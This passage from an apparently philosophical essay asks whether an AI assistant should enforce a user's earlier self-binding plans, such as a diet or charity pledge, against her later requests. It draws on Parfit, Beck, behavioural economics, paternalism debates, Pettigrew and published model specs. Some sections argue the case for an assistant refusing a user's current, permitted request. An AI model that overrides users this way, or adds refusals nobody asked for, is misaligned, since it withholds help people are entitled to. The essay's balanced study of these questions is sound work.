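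Without such a doubt, there is no case for deciding early. Verbeek gives the example of Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls disgusting but has noticed that slightly older boys do not. Like Ulysses, Mark expects his preferences to change, but he has no reason to distrust his later judgement. What is good for a boy of sixteen may differ from what is good for a boy of eleven, so Mark should not commit himself to avoiding girls.

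Under Bratman's theory, Alice's afternoon plan to diet still has some authority at midnight if nothing relevant has changed. The theory also explains why new information can take that authority away. Schelling imagines someone who has arranged to pay a penalty for smoking and then learns that they are terminally ill and may as well smoke. A reasonable planner would reconsider after such a diagnosis.

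But the theory explains how people should treat their own plans, which does not mean that others may enforce them. A passer-by might think Ulysses irrational for entering the bar and still have no right to drag him home. An assistant has more standing than a passer-by if its user asked it to help. Alice wanted to settle the question of fast food, and an assistant that reopens it each time she is hungry takes away much of the benefit of settling it.

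### The Russian and his wife

Mark would be foolish to bind himself against his future values, but not every such plan looks foolish. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent.

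He then asks his wife to promise to withhold her consent if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him. If he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist, and to regard the man who asks her to revoke the document as only his later self. She promises, but by middle age his ideals have faded. He asks her to revoke the document and says that he releases her from her promise.

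Parfit thinks she might well consider herself still bound. She may feel that she has obligations to two different people, and that doing what her husband now asks would betray the young man she loved and married. If so, her husband cannot release her, because she owes her loyalty to someone else.

#### Identity as a matter of degree

Parfit explains how the wife could think this by asking what makes someone the same person over time. Most people seem to assume that any future person must be either entirely them or someone else. He calls this the Simple View. On the Complex View, which he accepts, a person's identity over time consists of bodily and psychological links, and only the psychological ones matter morally. The psychological links include remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier intention and keeping a character trait.

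Parfit calls these direct links "connectedness", which comes in degrees, and distinguishes it from "continuity", which needs only a chain of such links. A woman of sixty may remember nothing about a particular day when she was ten. She still has continuity of memory with the girl she was if, on every day in between, she remembered the day before. But if her character and intentions have also changed, she is only weakly connected to the girl.

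Parfit compares a person to a nation. Once historians know how far the Norman Conquest disrupted England's people and political system, they have nothing further to discover about whether the same nation survived. They can still find it useful to speak of Anglo-Saxon and medieval England as successive nations. Similarly, when a person's character or convictions change greatly, one can speak of successive selves. Parfit means only that the psychological connections between parts of a life have weakened, not that several people live in one body.

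To draw a moral conclusion from this, Parfit assumes that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, it is more plausible to claim that it matters less. For example, many people think they owe less to distant relatives than to close ones. If the husband is only weakly connected to the young man, he may have little or no authority to release someone from a promise made to the young man. Parfit says the Complex View makes such claims more plausible but does not entail them.

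#### Clouded judgement and new ideals

It can be reasonable to hold someone to an earlier plan even if they are still the same self who made it. Parfit imagines asking a friend to promise never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. The friend can reasonably refuse him later, because addiction clouds judgement and begging does not simply cancel the promise. Parfit thinks the same may be true under extreme stress, pain, or an extraordinary temptation like the one Odysseus faced.

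Most people accept that someone who is thinking clearly can release another person from a promise made to them, even if the promise was to ignore any later release. The wife might take her husband's change of mind as proof that he can no longer think clearly, but Parfit supposes that she does not. Her remaining reason to keep the promise is her belief that she made it to an earlier self who no longer exists.

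Alice at midnight is closer to the smoker than to the Russian. Her psychological connections to herself that afternoon are about as strong as they can be, so a theory of successive selves gives the assistant no reason to refuse her. To justify refusing, the assistant has to claim that hunger and tiredness have clouded her judgement. That may be true, but Parfit's examples are much more extreme.

Even extreme cases can be hard to classify. Schelling asks what a surgeon should do when a patient who agreed to a painful operation to end chronic pain screams for it to stop. The pain of the operation may have clouded the patient's judgement, but the patient has also learned how bad that pain is, which they could not have known when they agreed.

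#### Whose later selves a promise can bind

Parfit thinks that changes in the person who makes a promise affect it differently from changes in the person who receives it. If the maker says, "I shall help you, and all your later selves," the promise still applies however much the recipient changes. But if the maker promises that all their own later selves will help, one could reply that people can bind only themselves.

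This asymmetry follows from how promises normally work. A person can promise to help a neighbour but cannot make a promise on the neighbour's behalf. On the Complex View, a person's own later selves can be like the neighbour. A promise to someone's earlier self may be especially binding. Parfit compares it to promising a man to help his children. Once the man has died, nobody can release the person who made the promise.

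An assistant could therefore make two different promises to a young user with strong ideals. It could promise to help the user and all their later selves, in which case it should probably stop enforcing those ideals when the user no longer holds them. Or it could promise to uphold the ideals even if the user later rejects them. Only the second promise resembles the wife's, and most people who ask an assistant to keep them to a plan will not have said which they want.

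### Beck's objections

In *Parfit and the Russians* (1989), the philosopher Simon Beck discusses the version of the story in Parfit's later book *Reasons and Persons*, in which the young man calls his later self "corrupted". Beck accepts Parfit's account of promises for the sake of argument, but thinks the Russian's plan is inconsistent with it. His main objection concerns the land.

The wife thinks her husband cannot release her from her promise because he is a different self from the young man. But if he is a different self, the young man had the right to give away only land that his own self would inherit, not land that the husband would inherit. If the young man's self were still there to inherit it, nobody would be asking to revoke the document. Parfit needs a relevant difference to explain why one self cannot cancel a promise made to another but can give away the other's land. Otherwise,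 Beck argues, he is using a new concept of promising, in which people can bind others.

A defender could reply that the law gives the document its force, and that the wife is only keeping her word. But if her husband is effectively someone else, she has promised one man that she will help him give away another man's property, and a promise to wrong a third person is not normally binding.

Beck also points out that the wife will have changed. The story seems to span about twenty years, and in the later book Parfit admits he remembers very little of his own life twenty years before. If twenty years is long enough to produce a new self in the husband, it is probably long enough to do so in the wife. By Parfit's asymmetry, her younger self could not bind her, so she may be free to consent.

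Parfit partly answers this in the 1973 paper, where he suggests that such promises matter most when the person who receives the promise changes faster than the person who makes it. The wife may have kept her ideals while her husband lost his. Beck replies that other changes matter too, since twenty years will weaken the wife's connections to her younger self even if her politics stay the same.

If these changes are only partial, the husband keeps some rights too. He has lost his socialism but still has many of the young man's memories, traits and projects. His wife made her promise to the whole man, not just to the socialist in him. If she keeps part of her obligation, he should keep part of his right to release her from it. Beck thinks nobody can say whether his remaining right cancels out her remaining obligation.

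Beck applies this reasoning to the couple's marriage. The usual wedding vow ends when one spouse dies, and Parfit compares the husband's loss of his ideals to a death. In that case the woman is a widow, and she has no say over the document because only a wife's consent can revoke it. The couple could have avoided this by promising to stay married to each other's later selves, but on Parfit's view neither could have bound their own later selves to keep that promise.

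These objections do not affect Parfit's claim that connectedness comes in degrees, but they make it much harder to use that claim to justify helping an earlier self against a later one. The objection about the land is the most serious, because it applies even if the wife has not changed at all.

### The assistant in the wife's position

Charitable giving is a closer parallel than dieting to the Russian's plan to give away his estates. Suppose Alice, at twenty-five, asks her assistant to give a tenth of her salary to charity every month. She tells it that she may lose her ideals, and that it should refuse to stop the payments if she does. At forty-five, after careful thought, she no longer believes in the cause and asks it to stop.

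The assistant is in much the same position as the wife. It agreed to uphold the plan, and Alice foresaw that she would ask to override it and why. If the assistant has kept the original instructions, its record of young Alice's wishes may be better than a spouse's memory. It could also have the wife's power of veto, if young Alice set up her bank account so that nobody could stop the payments without the assistant. Otherwise, Alice can stop them by calling the bank.

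The wife's reasons for loyalty apply less well to the assistant. She loved the young man, and he trusted her in particular with his ideals. She also presumably gives up a comfortable life on the estates when she refuses, so her husband can hardly accuse her of acting in her own interest. The assistant makes no such sacrifice, and its provider may profit more from one of Alice's selves than from another. Schelling warned that even bystanders have an interest in how others behave. After he gave up smoking, he preferred that the people around him not smoke either.

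Beck's point about the wife changing also applies to the assistant, and may apply more strongly. Over twenty years, the provider is likely to replace the model many times. The latest model can read the promise, but it is not obvious that the same model made it. Treating the provider as the one that made the promise avoids this problem, just as a bank must honour a standing order after all its original staff have left. But a company would then be holding Alice to her youthful ideals, and she could reasonably ask why it should give those more weight than her current beliefs.

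The objection about the land applies fully here. At forty-five, Alice is the one who earns the salary. She can cancel the instruction if she is the same self who gave it, and if she is a different enough self that she cannot cancel it, her younger self had no right to decide what happens to her wages.

### Plans made by others or in anger

Elster later became less confident that political constitutions work as Ulysses's ropes did. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000) to *Ulysses Unbound*, he credits a criticism from the historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that political actors only ever want to restrict other people. Elster thinks this is too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view that constitutions are essentially a form of self-binding. He points out that Ulysses bound himself to the mast but also put wax in the rowers' ears.

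His doubt concerns constitutions, and Alice's diet is different because she can restrict her own eating without restricting anyone else's. But a plan that looks personal may come from someone else. Schelling worried that if people could make binding vows, employers, parole boards and spouses would start demanding them. He cites a Los Angeles judge who offered probation to a mother convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to sterilisation. If Alice's husband insisted on the diet, or typed the instruction himself, the assistant would not be defending her autonomy by enforcing it.

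The earlier self may also have been the less reasonable one, as Merton's radio listeners were. People can make hot decisions to forestall cold ones, which reverses the traditional claim about precommitment that Elster (2003) discusses in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*. Elster notes in the preface that people precommit themselves against anger but also to anger, to get their way. Schelling likewise feared that the wrong self might act first, as when Mr Hyde makes Dr Jekyll keep a supply of the drink that turns him into Hyde. If Alice tells her assistant in a rage never to let her contact her brother again, the assistant should not treat her calmer request the next morning as a lapse.

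The case for enforcement is strongest when Alice made the plan herself, while calm, and foresaw the temptation that now makes her want to drop it. If her late-night craving is what she predicted and nothing else has changed, the assistant has good reason to refuse to place the order, as she asked. That reason is weaker if the craving is too mild to impair her judgement. If her values have changed and she is thinking clearly, the case for following her earlier instruction is much more doubtful. To enforce it, the assistant would have to treat her as a different self from the one who gave the instruction, yet still let that earlier self decide how she lives and spends her money.

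## The case for serving long-term well-being, and the charge of paternalism

Alice may have been wrong to plan the diet, and she may be wrong to order the fast food. An assistant could try to do what is best for her over her whole life, and treat her two instructions only as evidence of what that is. It would then help her drop a harmful diet even if she wanted to keep it, and might discourage the fast food even if she had never planned to avoid it. To do this, it needs a way to judge her choices regardless of when she made them.

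### The long-run criterion

Behavioural economists often use the long-run criterion, which judges a person's choices by the beta-delta formula with beta set to 1. This keeps the person's own tastes and steady discount factor and removes only the extra weight on the present. O'Donoghue and Rabin used it in their 1999 paper on procrastination, where they imagined consulting the person at an earlier date, when every consequence still lay in the future.

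In the exercise example, the session feels like −2 on the day but is worth −6 + 8 = +2 with β at 1, so skipping it is a mistake that leaves the person 2 units worse off. The free candy is worth 2 − 3 = −1, so eating it is also a mistake.

The criterion matches the planner's choice in both examples, but it does not always favour the plan. If the person wakes up with a sore knee and the session will now take 9 units of effort, the session is worth −1 and they should skip it. The criterion also applies to naive users, who never saw a reason to make a plan.

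The extra weight people give the present could simply be a preference, so economists need a reason to call it a mistake. One reason is that a person gives the effort of a task this extra weight only when it is time to act, but wants to do the task when asked the day before.

Repeated choices give another reason to serve long-term well-being. Suppose someone has 52 weekly sessions ahead, starting today, and must choose now between going to all of them and going to none. Today's session is worth −2 to them and each of the other 51 is worth +1, so going to all of them is worth +49. Even with their present bias, they would rather always go than never go, and this holds as long as they have at least four sessions left, including that day's. They would most like to skip today and go to the other 51, but next week they will want to skip that day's session too. If they give in every time, they will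 go to none, an outcome they would have rejected at almost any point in the year.

This second argument does not apply to a one-time indulgence, because Alice cannot gain from a general rule against giving in if she will face the temptation only once. Under the criterion, the indulgence is still a mistake, but only because the criterion favors the preferences Alice has at other times, when she is not enjoying it.

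### A more cautious criterion

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel are more reluctant to call a choice a mistake. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), they propose that one option is clearly better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. This must hold across circumstances, including the time of choosing, so neither option is clearly better if someone chooses one in advance and the other on the day.

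The exercise example shows how much this matters. The benefit is again 8, β is 0.5 and δ is 1.

| Effort | Choice the day before | Choice on the day | Long-run criterion | Bernheim and Rangel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Go | Go | Going is better (+5) | Going is better |
| 6 | Go | Stay at home | Going is better (+2) | No verdict |
| 9 | Stay at home | Stay at home | Staying is better (−1) | Staying is better |

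The cautious criterion is inconclusive for exactly the sessions that people plan and then skip. An assistant that used it could never justify a refusal with present bias alone.

Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to disregard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the situation. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that these visitors want to be hit. Economists disagree about whether present bias resembles this error. Someone who stays in bed instead of exercising usually knows the benefits of exercise. Alice likewise knows what is in a burger, so her order is harder to disregard than the visitors' decision to step into the road.

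The planner may also be the one who misjudges. Bernheim and Dmitry Taubinsky have since pointed out that people who decide from a distance may think too abstractly and undervalue the pleasure of the moment. The marketing researchers Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan found some evidence of this in *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006), where they asked people about past choices between work and pleasure. Regret about having too little fun grew as the choices receded into the past, while regret about working too little faded. If Alice's diet allows no exceptions, she may wish in twenty years that she had gone out for more late burgers with her friends. An assistant that cares about her whole life has to take that regret as seriously as the regret she would feel the morning after a burger.

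### The inner rational agent

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to correcting people's choices in this way. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), they argue that behavioural economists picture a person as a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences. Economists who set β to 1 are trying to undo the distortion and recover what the agent wants. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden find no psychological evidence that people contain such an agent.

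They discuss a cafeteria, made famous by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, where customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. Suppose a customer takes cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is. Even with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control, this customer might still want the cake more when it is in front. This would not be an error of reasoning, because reasoning does not settle how much anyone should like cake. There may be no answer to what the customer really prefers.

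The same may be true of Alice. Burgers appeal to her more when she is hungry. If she weren't hungry and tired, she would want what she wanted in the afternoon, but that doesn't show that her afternoon preference was the real one, because it only describes what she would want in different circumstances.

Sunstein replied to Sugden in 2018 that many people know they have a self-control problem and want help with it, so they are better off by their own judgement when they get it. This fits Alice well because she told the assistant what she wanted, so it does not need to infer a hidden preference from her behaviour. But the reply supports only the help she asked for, and does not justify trying to improve the life of a user who never mentioned a problem.

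An assistant can also correct some mistakes without any theory of what people really want. If Alice orders a fried sandwich because she thinks it is grilled, the assistant can tell her it is fried.

The argument from repeated choices also survives the critique, because it relies on the preferences people have in the moment, including their present bias. If Alice would agree, even at midnight, that she would rather give up all her late orders than place all of them, the assistant can appeal to that preference. The appeal may not persuade her, since she could still prefer to order tonight and stop tomorrow.

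### Proposals for AI assistants

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) raise the same problem for AI assistants in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. They distinguish the preferences people reveal by their choices from the ones they would ideally have. An assistant that learns only from choices may satisfy its users' short-term goals at the expense of their well-being. Gabriel and colleagues regard how to balance the two as one of the most important open questions in assistant design.

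Much of the difficulty is in measuring well-being. Nobody can observe it directly, so developers have to choose a proxy, and even reasonable proxies can be poor. Gabriel and colleagues cite a study of people near the end of life, in which illness explained only 20 per cent of the variation in how they rated their own well-being. An assistant that tracked Alice's weight and blood pressure could improve both and still miss most of what makes her life go well. Users may also adapt to their assistant until the original proxy is no longer a good measure of their well-being. Gabriel and colleagues suggest, among other things, that an assistant could offer several plans with different trade-offs and let the user choose.

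In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) describe a trade-off between present and future selves. They ask whether an assistant should satisfy its user's immediate preferences or challenge them for the user's long-term benefit, and how it should discount one against the other. They connect this to competence, the experience of mastering something, which psychologists count among people's basic needs. An assistant that does everything immediately may leave its user less able to do things alone. It could add friction so that users keep their skills, or use evidence and argument to help them change their behaviour. However, Kirk and colleagues add the condition "if this is sought by the user". Alice meets this condition, but many users do not.

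Some long-term harms involve no conflict between what users planned and what they want now. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) uses "alignment myopia" to mean a narrow focus in training on users' immediate preferences, with too little attention to later consequences. It cites a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI. They became more productive at first, but their expertise gradually eroded. A doctor in this position may never have planned to protect their skills because they did not notice losing them. An assistant that only followed instructions, whether old or new, would have no reason to mention the loss. This is the best argument for giving an assistant some concern for its users' long-term interests, though it supports a warning more clearly than a refusal to help.

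Denton and colleagues do not want developers to replace immediate preferences with "a single fixed conception of long-term welfare". Standards of well-being differ between people and cultures, and what benefits one person may harm others. As a warning, they cite recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on social media and streaming sites. When platforms moved from counting clicks to measuring long-term value, they mostly measured whether users kept coming back, which shows that a company can pursue a long-term goal that has little to do with its users' lives.

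#### An opt-in well-being mode

The most detailed proposal is in *Position*, a paper by Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) for the machine learning conference ICML. They want every provider to offer at least one widely accessible mode optimised for long-term well-being, which users would have to switch on. Users would also choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge, which does what they ask; a collaborator, which thinks the matter through with them; or a coach, which challenges them. When the assistant pushes back, it should briefly explain why by referring to the user's own goals or to evidence, and the user can overrule it.

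Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Answering that the other person is probably just busy may be reasonable each time, but over several weeks it can keep the user from facing the truth. A developer who rates the answers one at a time will not see this. Anderson and colleagues therefore propose following up with users who agree to it, days or weeks later, to measure outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals. Developers could then train models to produce whole conversations that users are later glad to have had, but this is the most expensive method they discuss because it requires collecting outcomes over time.

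To explain why people should want such an assistant, they compare it with a parent who refuses a child's request for candy, a therapist who questions a client's story and a mentor who criticises a bad idea. The comparison with the parent is the least helpful, because parents have an authority over children that nobody has over Alice, who is an adult. Therapists and mentors can disagree with adults without controlling what they do next, and so can the proposed coach. If Alice chose the coach, it would remind her at midnight why she wanted the diet, but place the order if she insisted. This is less than she originally asked for, because the override that protects her from the provider's judgement also stops her from binding herself.

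### The assistant's own discount rate

An assistant that sets β to 1 still needs a value for δ to determine how much to discount the future. It should use Alice's, but it may not know it. There is some evidence that language models would choose very different values in that case.

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a test that economists use on people. Each model faced eight choices between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell by one cent with each choice, from 20 cents to 13, and the model had to name the first choice at which it would rather wait. From these answers, the researchers calculated discount factors ranging from 0.62 to 0.95.

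One model chose the later payment as soon as the earlier one fell to 19 cents. A DeepSeek model did so only when it fell to 14. The first model's choices imply that a reward delayed by three weeks keeps at least 95 per cent of its value, and the second's imply that it keeps between 70 and 75 per cent. Suppose the exercise session still takes 6 units of effort but its 8 units of benefit arrive three weeks later. At the first rate, the benefit is worth at least 7.6 today, so the person should go. At the second, it is worth at most 6, so they gain nothing by going. Two assistants that both set β to 1 could therefore still give opposite advice.

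The researchers also told the models to focus on the future or the present, and measured how far their discount factors moved. The largest possible change was 0.33, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini came close to it. Some others, including GPT-4o, discounted the future more heavily when told to focus on it. Two models gave the same answer in every trial. None of the models adjusted when told that it was a person living in Iran, the United States or Europe. DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini chose patiently when told to answer as an AI.

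Both payments are in the future, so this experiment measures discounting but cannot detect present bias. The amounts were tiny and hypothetical, and a model's answer about its own 20 cents may not predict its advice about a user's diet. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. Even so, the results give developers a reason to test how an assistant weighs sooner against later rewards before letting it decide what is good for someone in the long run.

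### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

Both companies have published documents that describe how they want their models to behave, and both reject engagement as a goal in itself. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains its public rules for its models, OpenAI states that it intends to optimise responses for "user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". In October 2025, it added a section to the Model Spec against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

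*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its model Claude, says that Claude should care about users' long-term well-being and not serve their short-term impulses at its expense. Claude should not try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake. Reliance is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants working code but does not want to learn programming. The document also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to lean towards their autonomy when a legal activity endangers only themselves.

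The companies differ more over how much the model should judge for itself. OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative, because the company would then be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people. Its models rank instructions by whether they come from OpenAI, developers or users. Alice gave both of her instructions as a user, so they rank equally, but under the Model Spec a later message overrides an earlier instruction at the same level if it contradicts it. Read literally, this favours the midnight order. Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement of what Alice would endorse. That could support reminding her about the diet, though Anthropic's emphasis on autonomy counts against refusing her.

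These are statements of intention. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as partly a target, and Anthropic warned when it published the constitution that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it.

### When a refusal is paternalistic

Paternalism means overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft paternalism, which overrides a choice only when it is not fully voluntary, from hard paternalism, which overrides fully voluntary choices as well. In John Stuart Mill's standard example, someone is about to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. If there is no time to warn them, Mill thought anyone may seize them, because they do not want to fall into the river. If they know about the danger and still want to cross, only a hard paternalist would stop them.

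These terms are separate from hard and soft commitment devices. A bank that offers a hard device to willing customers is not overriding anyone.

Feinberg thought that the more dangerous and irreversible a choice is, the more fully voluntary it must be. Ordering one burger is neither very dangerous nor irreversible, so a tired and hungry Alice probably meets the standard. A soft paternalist who did not know about her diet would place the order. The assistant could justify refusing only by appealing to what she asked for in the afternoon.

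Sarah Conly defends hard paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that people make predictable mistakes that defeat their own long-term goals, and that the state may stop them if doing so does more good than harm. She would ban cigarettes on these grounds. But she is defending laws, which legislators pass in public and voters can reverse. An AI provider that decided what its users may eat would answer to its shareholders, and it would know much less about each user's goals than Conly's argument requires.

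A refusal to order food can therefore be acceptable or objectionable, even if the assistant uses the same words. It depends on whose judgement the assistant is enforcing, whether the user authorised it, and whether the user can leave.

| What the assistant does | Whose judgement it enforces | Did Alice authorise it? | Can Alice get the food anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses fast food because she asked it to | Her own, from that afternoon | Yes, though she now wants to withdraw | Yes, from another app |
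| Refuses her wine because she wants to be healthier | Partly the provider's | Doubtful | Yes, from another app |
| Refuses every user any food that the provider considers unhealthy | The provider's | No | Yes, from another app |
| Argues with her as a coach, then places the order | None, since she decides | Yes, if she chose that role | Yes, by insisting |

In the first case, the assistant is enforcing Alice's own plan. Whether it is also acting paternalistically depends on whether her midnight request withdraws her permission. If it does, the assistant is overriding a voluntary choice, and her plan no longer justifies doing so. Even then, the provider is not substituting its own values for hers. In the third case, the provider does substitute its values for the user's, and a user who never asked for help with their diet has good reason to object.

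The case of the wine shows how easily the first can turn into the third. Alice asked for help to be healthier and for a refusal of unhealthy food, but she did not define "unhealthy". If she does not decide whether the word covers pizza, or a salad with a heavy dressing, the assistant will apply the provider's idea of health instead. It can reduce this problem by asking her for examples when she makes the plan. If her instructions are still unclear at midnight, it should do what she asks, because it cannot claim to be enforcing a decision she never made.

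Authorisation also requires more than accepting the terms of service. Anderson and colleagues concede that an opt-in mode does not remove all paternalism, since defaults, labels and interface design still steer people, and they want auditors to examine these as well. A user who switches on a "well-being mode" may not realise that it will argue with them about what to eat for dinner. Alice's instruction is much better evidence of consent, because she named the food and asked for the refusal herself.

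How easily she can leave depends on how much else the assistant does for her. If it is one app among several on her phone, its refusal delays her by thirty seconds. If it also holds her payment details, does all her shopping and has years of notes about her life, she may find it hard to order without it and harder to replace it. The provider would then need a much better reason to refuse her the same burger under the same instructions.

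## The case for weighing all of a person's selves

Under each of the three views so far, a single standard decides what Alice should have for dinner: what she wants now, what she planned earlier, or what is good for her over her whole life. On a fourth view, the assistant should consider what she wants at every stage of her life, give no single stage full authority, and look for the choice that is best for all of them together.

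A person's preferences at one moment can be a poor guide to choices that affect the rest of their life. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park at the age of ninety if he pays in an extra £50 this month. Erik would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety, so it would be foolish to decide by his present tastes. Deciding only by future tastes would also be a mistake, because people's present ideals would count for nothing whenever they expected to lose them.

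### A weighted average

In a later blog post, Pettigrew recalls writing the book after trying for a long time to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. He proposes thinking of a person as something like a company whose members are that person's past, present and future selves. The present self runs the company and should decide on behalf of all its members.

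To do this, the present self takes a weighted average of how good each outcome is according to each self. The value of an option a is

V(a) = Σₛ Pₐ(s) × (α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s))

Here s is a possible outcome, and Pₐ(s) is how likely the person now thinks it is if they choose a. U₁(s) is how good that outcome is according to the self at time 1, and α₁ is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1.

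The formula uses only the present self's beliefs. All the selves want accurate beliefs, so none of them can object if the present self relies on its best estimate of the facts, though they could object if it considered only its own values.

Pettigrew's example of Fernando resembles Parfit's example of the Russian nobleman. Fernando's pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his pension to charity once he retires. If he accepts, he cannot reverse the decision. He likes the idea now but expects that in retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children. Suppose the present Fernando and the retired Fernando rate the outcomes as follows.

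| | Money goes to charity | Money goes to his children |
|---|---|---|
| Fernando now | 10 | 4 |
| Fernando in retirement | 2 | 9 |
| Average with equal weights | 6 | 6.5 |
| Average with 60% on Fernando now | 6.8 | 6 |
| Average with 60% on retired Fernando | 5.2 | 7 |

If his selves have equal weight, Fernando should turn the scheme down, though only by a narrow margin. He should accept it if his present self has more than about 54 per cent of the weight. Being unsure whether his values will change makes no difference, because if they stay the same he will give the money to charity with or without the scheme.

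The average can also favour a compromise that neither self would rank first. If both Fernandos rate an even split at 8, it has the highest average under all three sets of weights. An assistant could look for similar compromises for Alice, such as a smaller order or one takeaway a week.

### Past wishes and temptation

Many philosophers think a person's past wishes should count for nothing once the person no longer has them. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies with the case of Blandine, who for years wanted to be a musician. She gave up time with her friends to practise, and she studied hard so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and she now wants to study physics. Her earlier selves earned her the university place, but they did the work for the sake of music.

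Pettigrew argues that someone who has justly benefited from an earlier self's sacrifices should give that self's wishes some weight, though perhaps not enough to decide the matter. By this standard, Alice owes little to the self who typed an instruction this afternoon, but she would owe more to past selves who had kept to a hard diet for six months.

A midnight craving may not deserve separate weight. Economists often model temptation as a brief change in preferences, but Pettigrew objects that tempted people feel pulled in two directions, which they wouldn't if their preferences had switched. He thinks they keep their values while an urge interferes with acting on them. His example is Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants to call a priest, though his values probably haven't changed. Pettigrew contrasts him with Brenda, an atheist whose values do change when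 she finds God in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*. She is fatally injured on the way home and also calls a priest.

If Pettigrew is right, Alice's values stay the same during a lapse, so her plan scores higher in the average than the lapse does. If her values have really changed, the new ones count. So the assistant has to decide which has happened before it can calculate the average.

### Connectedness or equal weights

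Pettigrew finds few rules that every rational person must follow when weighting their selves. He suggests that people may give more weight to the selves they are more closely connected to, in Parfit's sense of sharing memories, beliefs and character. People usually have more in common with their self next month than with their self in thirty years, and may care about it more, just as they care more about close friends than about strangers.

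The philosopher Arif Ahmed objects that connectedness does not fade at a steady rate. People forget scratching their nose within minutes but remember a friend's news about a baby for years. Someone's connection to their future selves therefore falls quickly over the next hour, but is almost the same a year from now as a year and an hour from now. Hyperbolic discounting has the same shape, so weighting future selves by connectedness can cause the same reversals. A person who did this could plan a diet in the afternoon and abandon it at midnight, following the rule correctly both times.

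Fernando's case shows a similar problem. If whichever self is deciding gets 60 per cent of the weight, he signs up now but in retirement wishes he could withdraw.

Ahmed considers such reversals irrational because other people can exploit them. Pettigrew imagines someone who prefers the musical *Hamilton* in the morning. A friend offers them a free ticket to *In the Heights*, but they pay a little for a *Hamilton* ticket instead. In the afternoon they prefer *In the Heights* and pay again to swap, so they end up with a ticket they could have had for nothing. Pettigrew accepts that changing weights can lead to this, but denies that it makes a person irrational, since they have no reason to expect that series of offers. This reply is less convincing for Alice, because she can change her mind about dinner every day and so may have reason to expect the reversal.

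Equal, fixed weights would prevent these reversals and favour lasting preferences over brief ones. If every hour of Alice's day had the same weight and she wanted fast food during only one of them, her preferences during the other hours would easily outweigh the craving unless it was very strong.

Pettigrew objects to requiring equal weights because they can alienate people from their own decisions. He feels barely connected to the person he will be in fifty years, and would not see a choice as his own if it gave that person as much say as his present self. He thinks people can rationally adopt equal weights but do not have to.

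### Who chooses the weights

Fernando can choose his own weights, but an assistant has to get Alice's from somewhere. If it asks her at midnight, she can give all the weight to her hungry self, and the average is then just her current request. If it uses the weights she chose in the afternoon, it again holds her to an earlier plan, this time about weights rather than food. If the provider chooses them, she can object that this is paternalistic.

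The average therefore does not settle the dispute between the other views, but it can show how much they disagree. With Fernando's ratings, people arguing about the pension scheme need only decide whether his present self deserves more than 54 per cent of the weight.

Even that depends on having the ratings. Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, objects that Pettigrew asks too much of real people, who would have to compare the strength of their current preferences with those of selves they barely remember or cannot foresee. An assistant with years of notes might help with the past selves, but it has no notes from the future ones. Fernando's present rating of 10 and future rating of 9 also can't be meaningfully combined unless they are on the same scale.

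Viganò's own theory does not assign weights to selves. She argues that present and future selves have equal moral standing, because when a self exists does not affect its worth. The present self may pursue its own aims, but it must not destroy the health, education, income or other resources that any later self would need to pursue different aims. For example, a young athlete may train for a professional career but should also get an education. A later self with different core principles may abandon the earlier self's projects.

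Viganò's view suits large commitments better than small ones. An assistant that followed it could help the young Alice give a tenth of her salary to charity, but would have to let the older Alice stop. It would have little reason to intervene over one burger, which leaves her future selves free to live as they like, though years of eating badly might limit that freedom.

### Modelling a person who changes

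In Pettigrew's examples, people mostly change through their own choices or with age. An assistant can also change its user, and may score better if it does. Carroll and colleagues analyse this problem with an extension of the Markov decision process, or MDP, a standard model of how a machine should act over time.

In an ordinary MDP, the machine is in a state s, takes an action a and moves to a new state s′, with probabilities given by a transition function T. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score over a horizon of H steps. The reward function never changes, and this amounts to assuming that the person always judges the same event in the same way.

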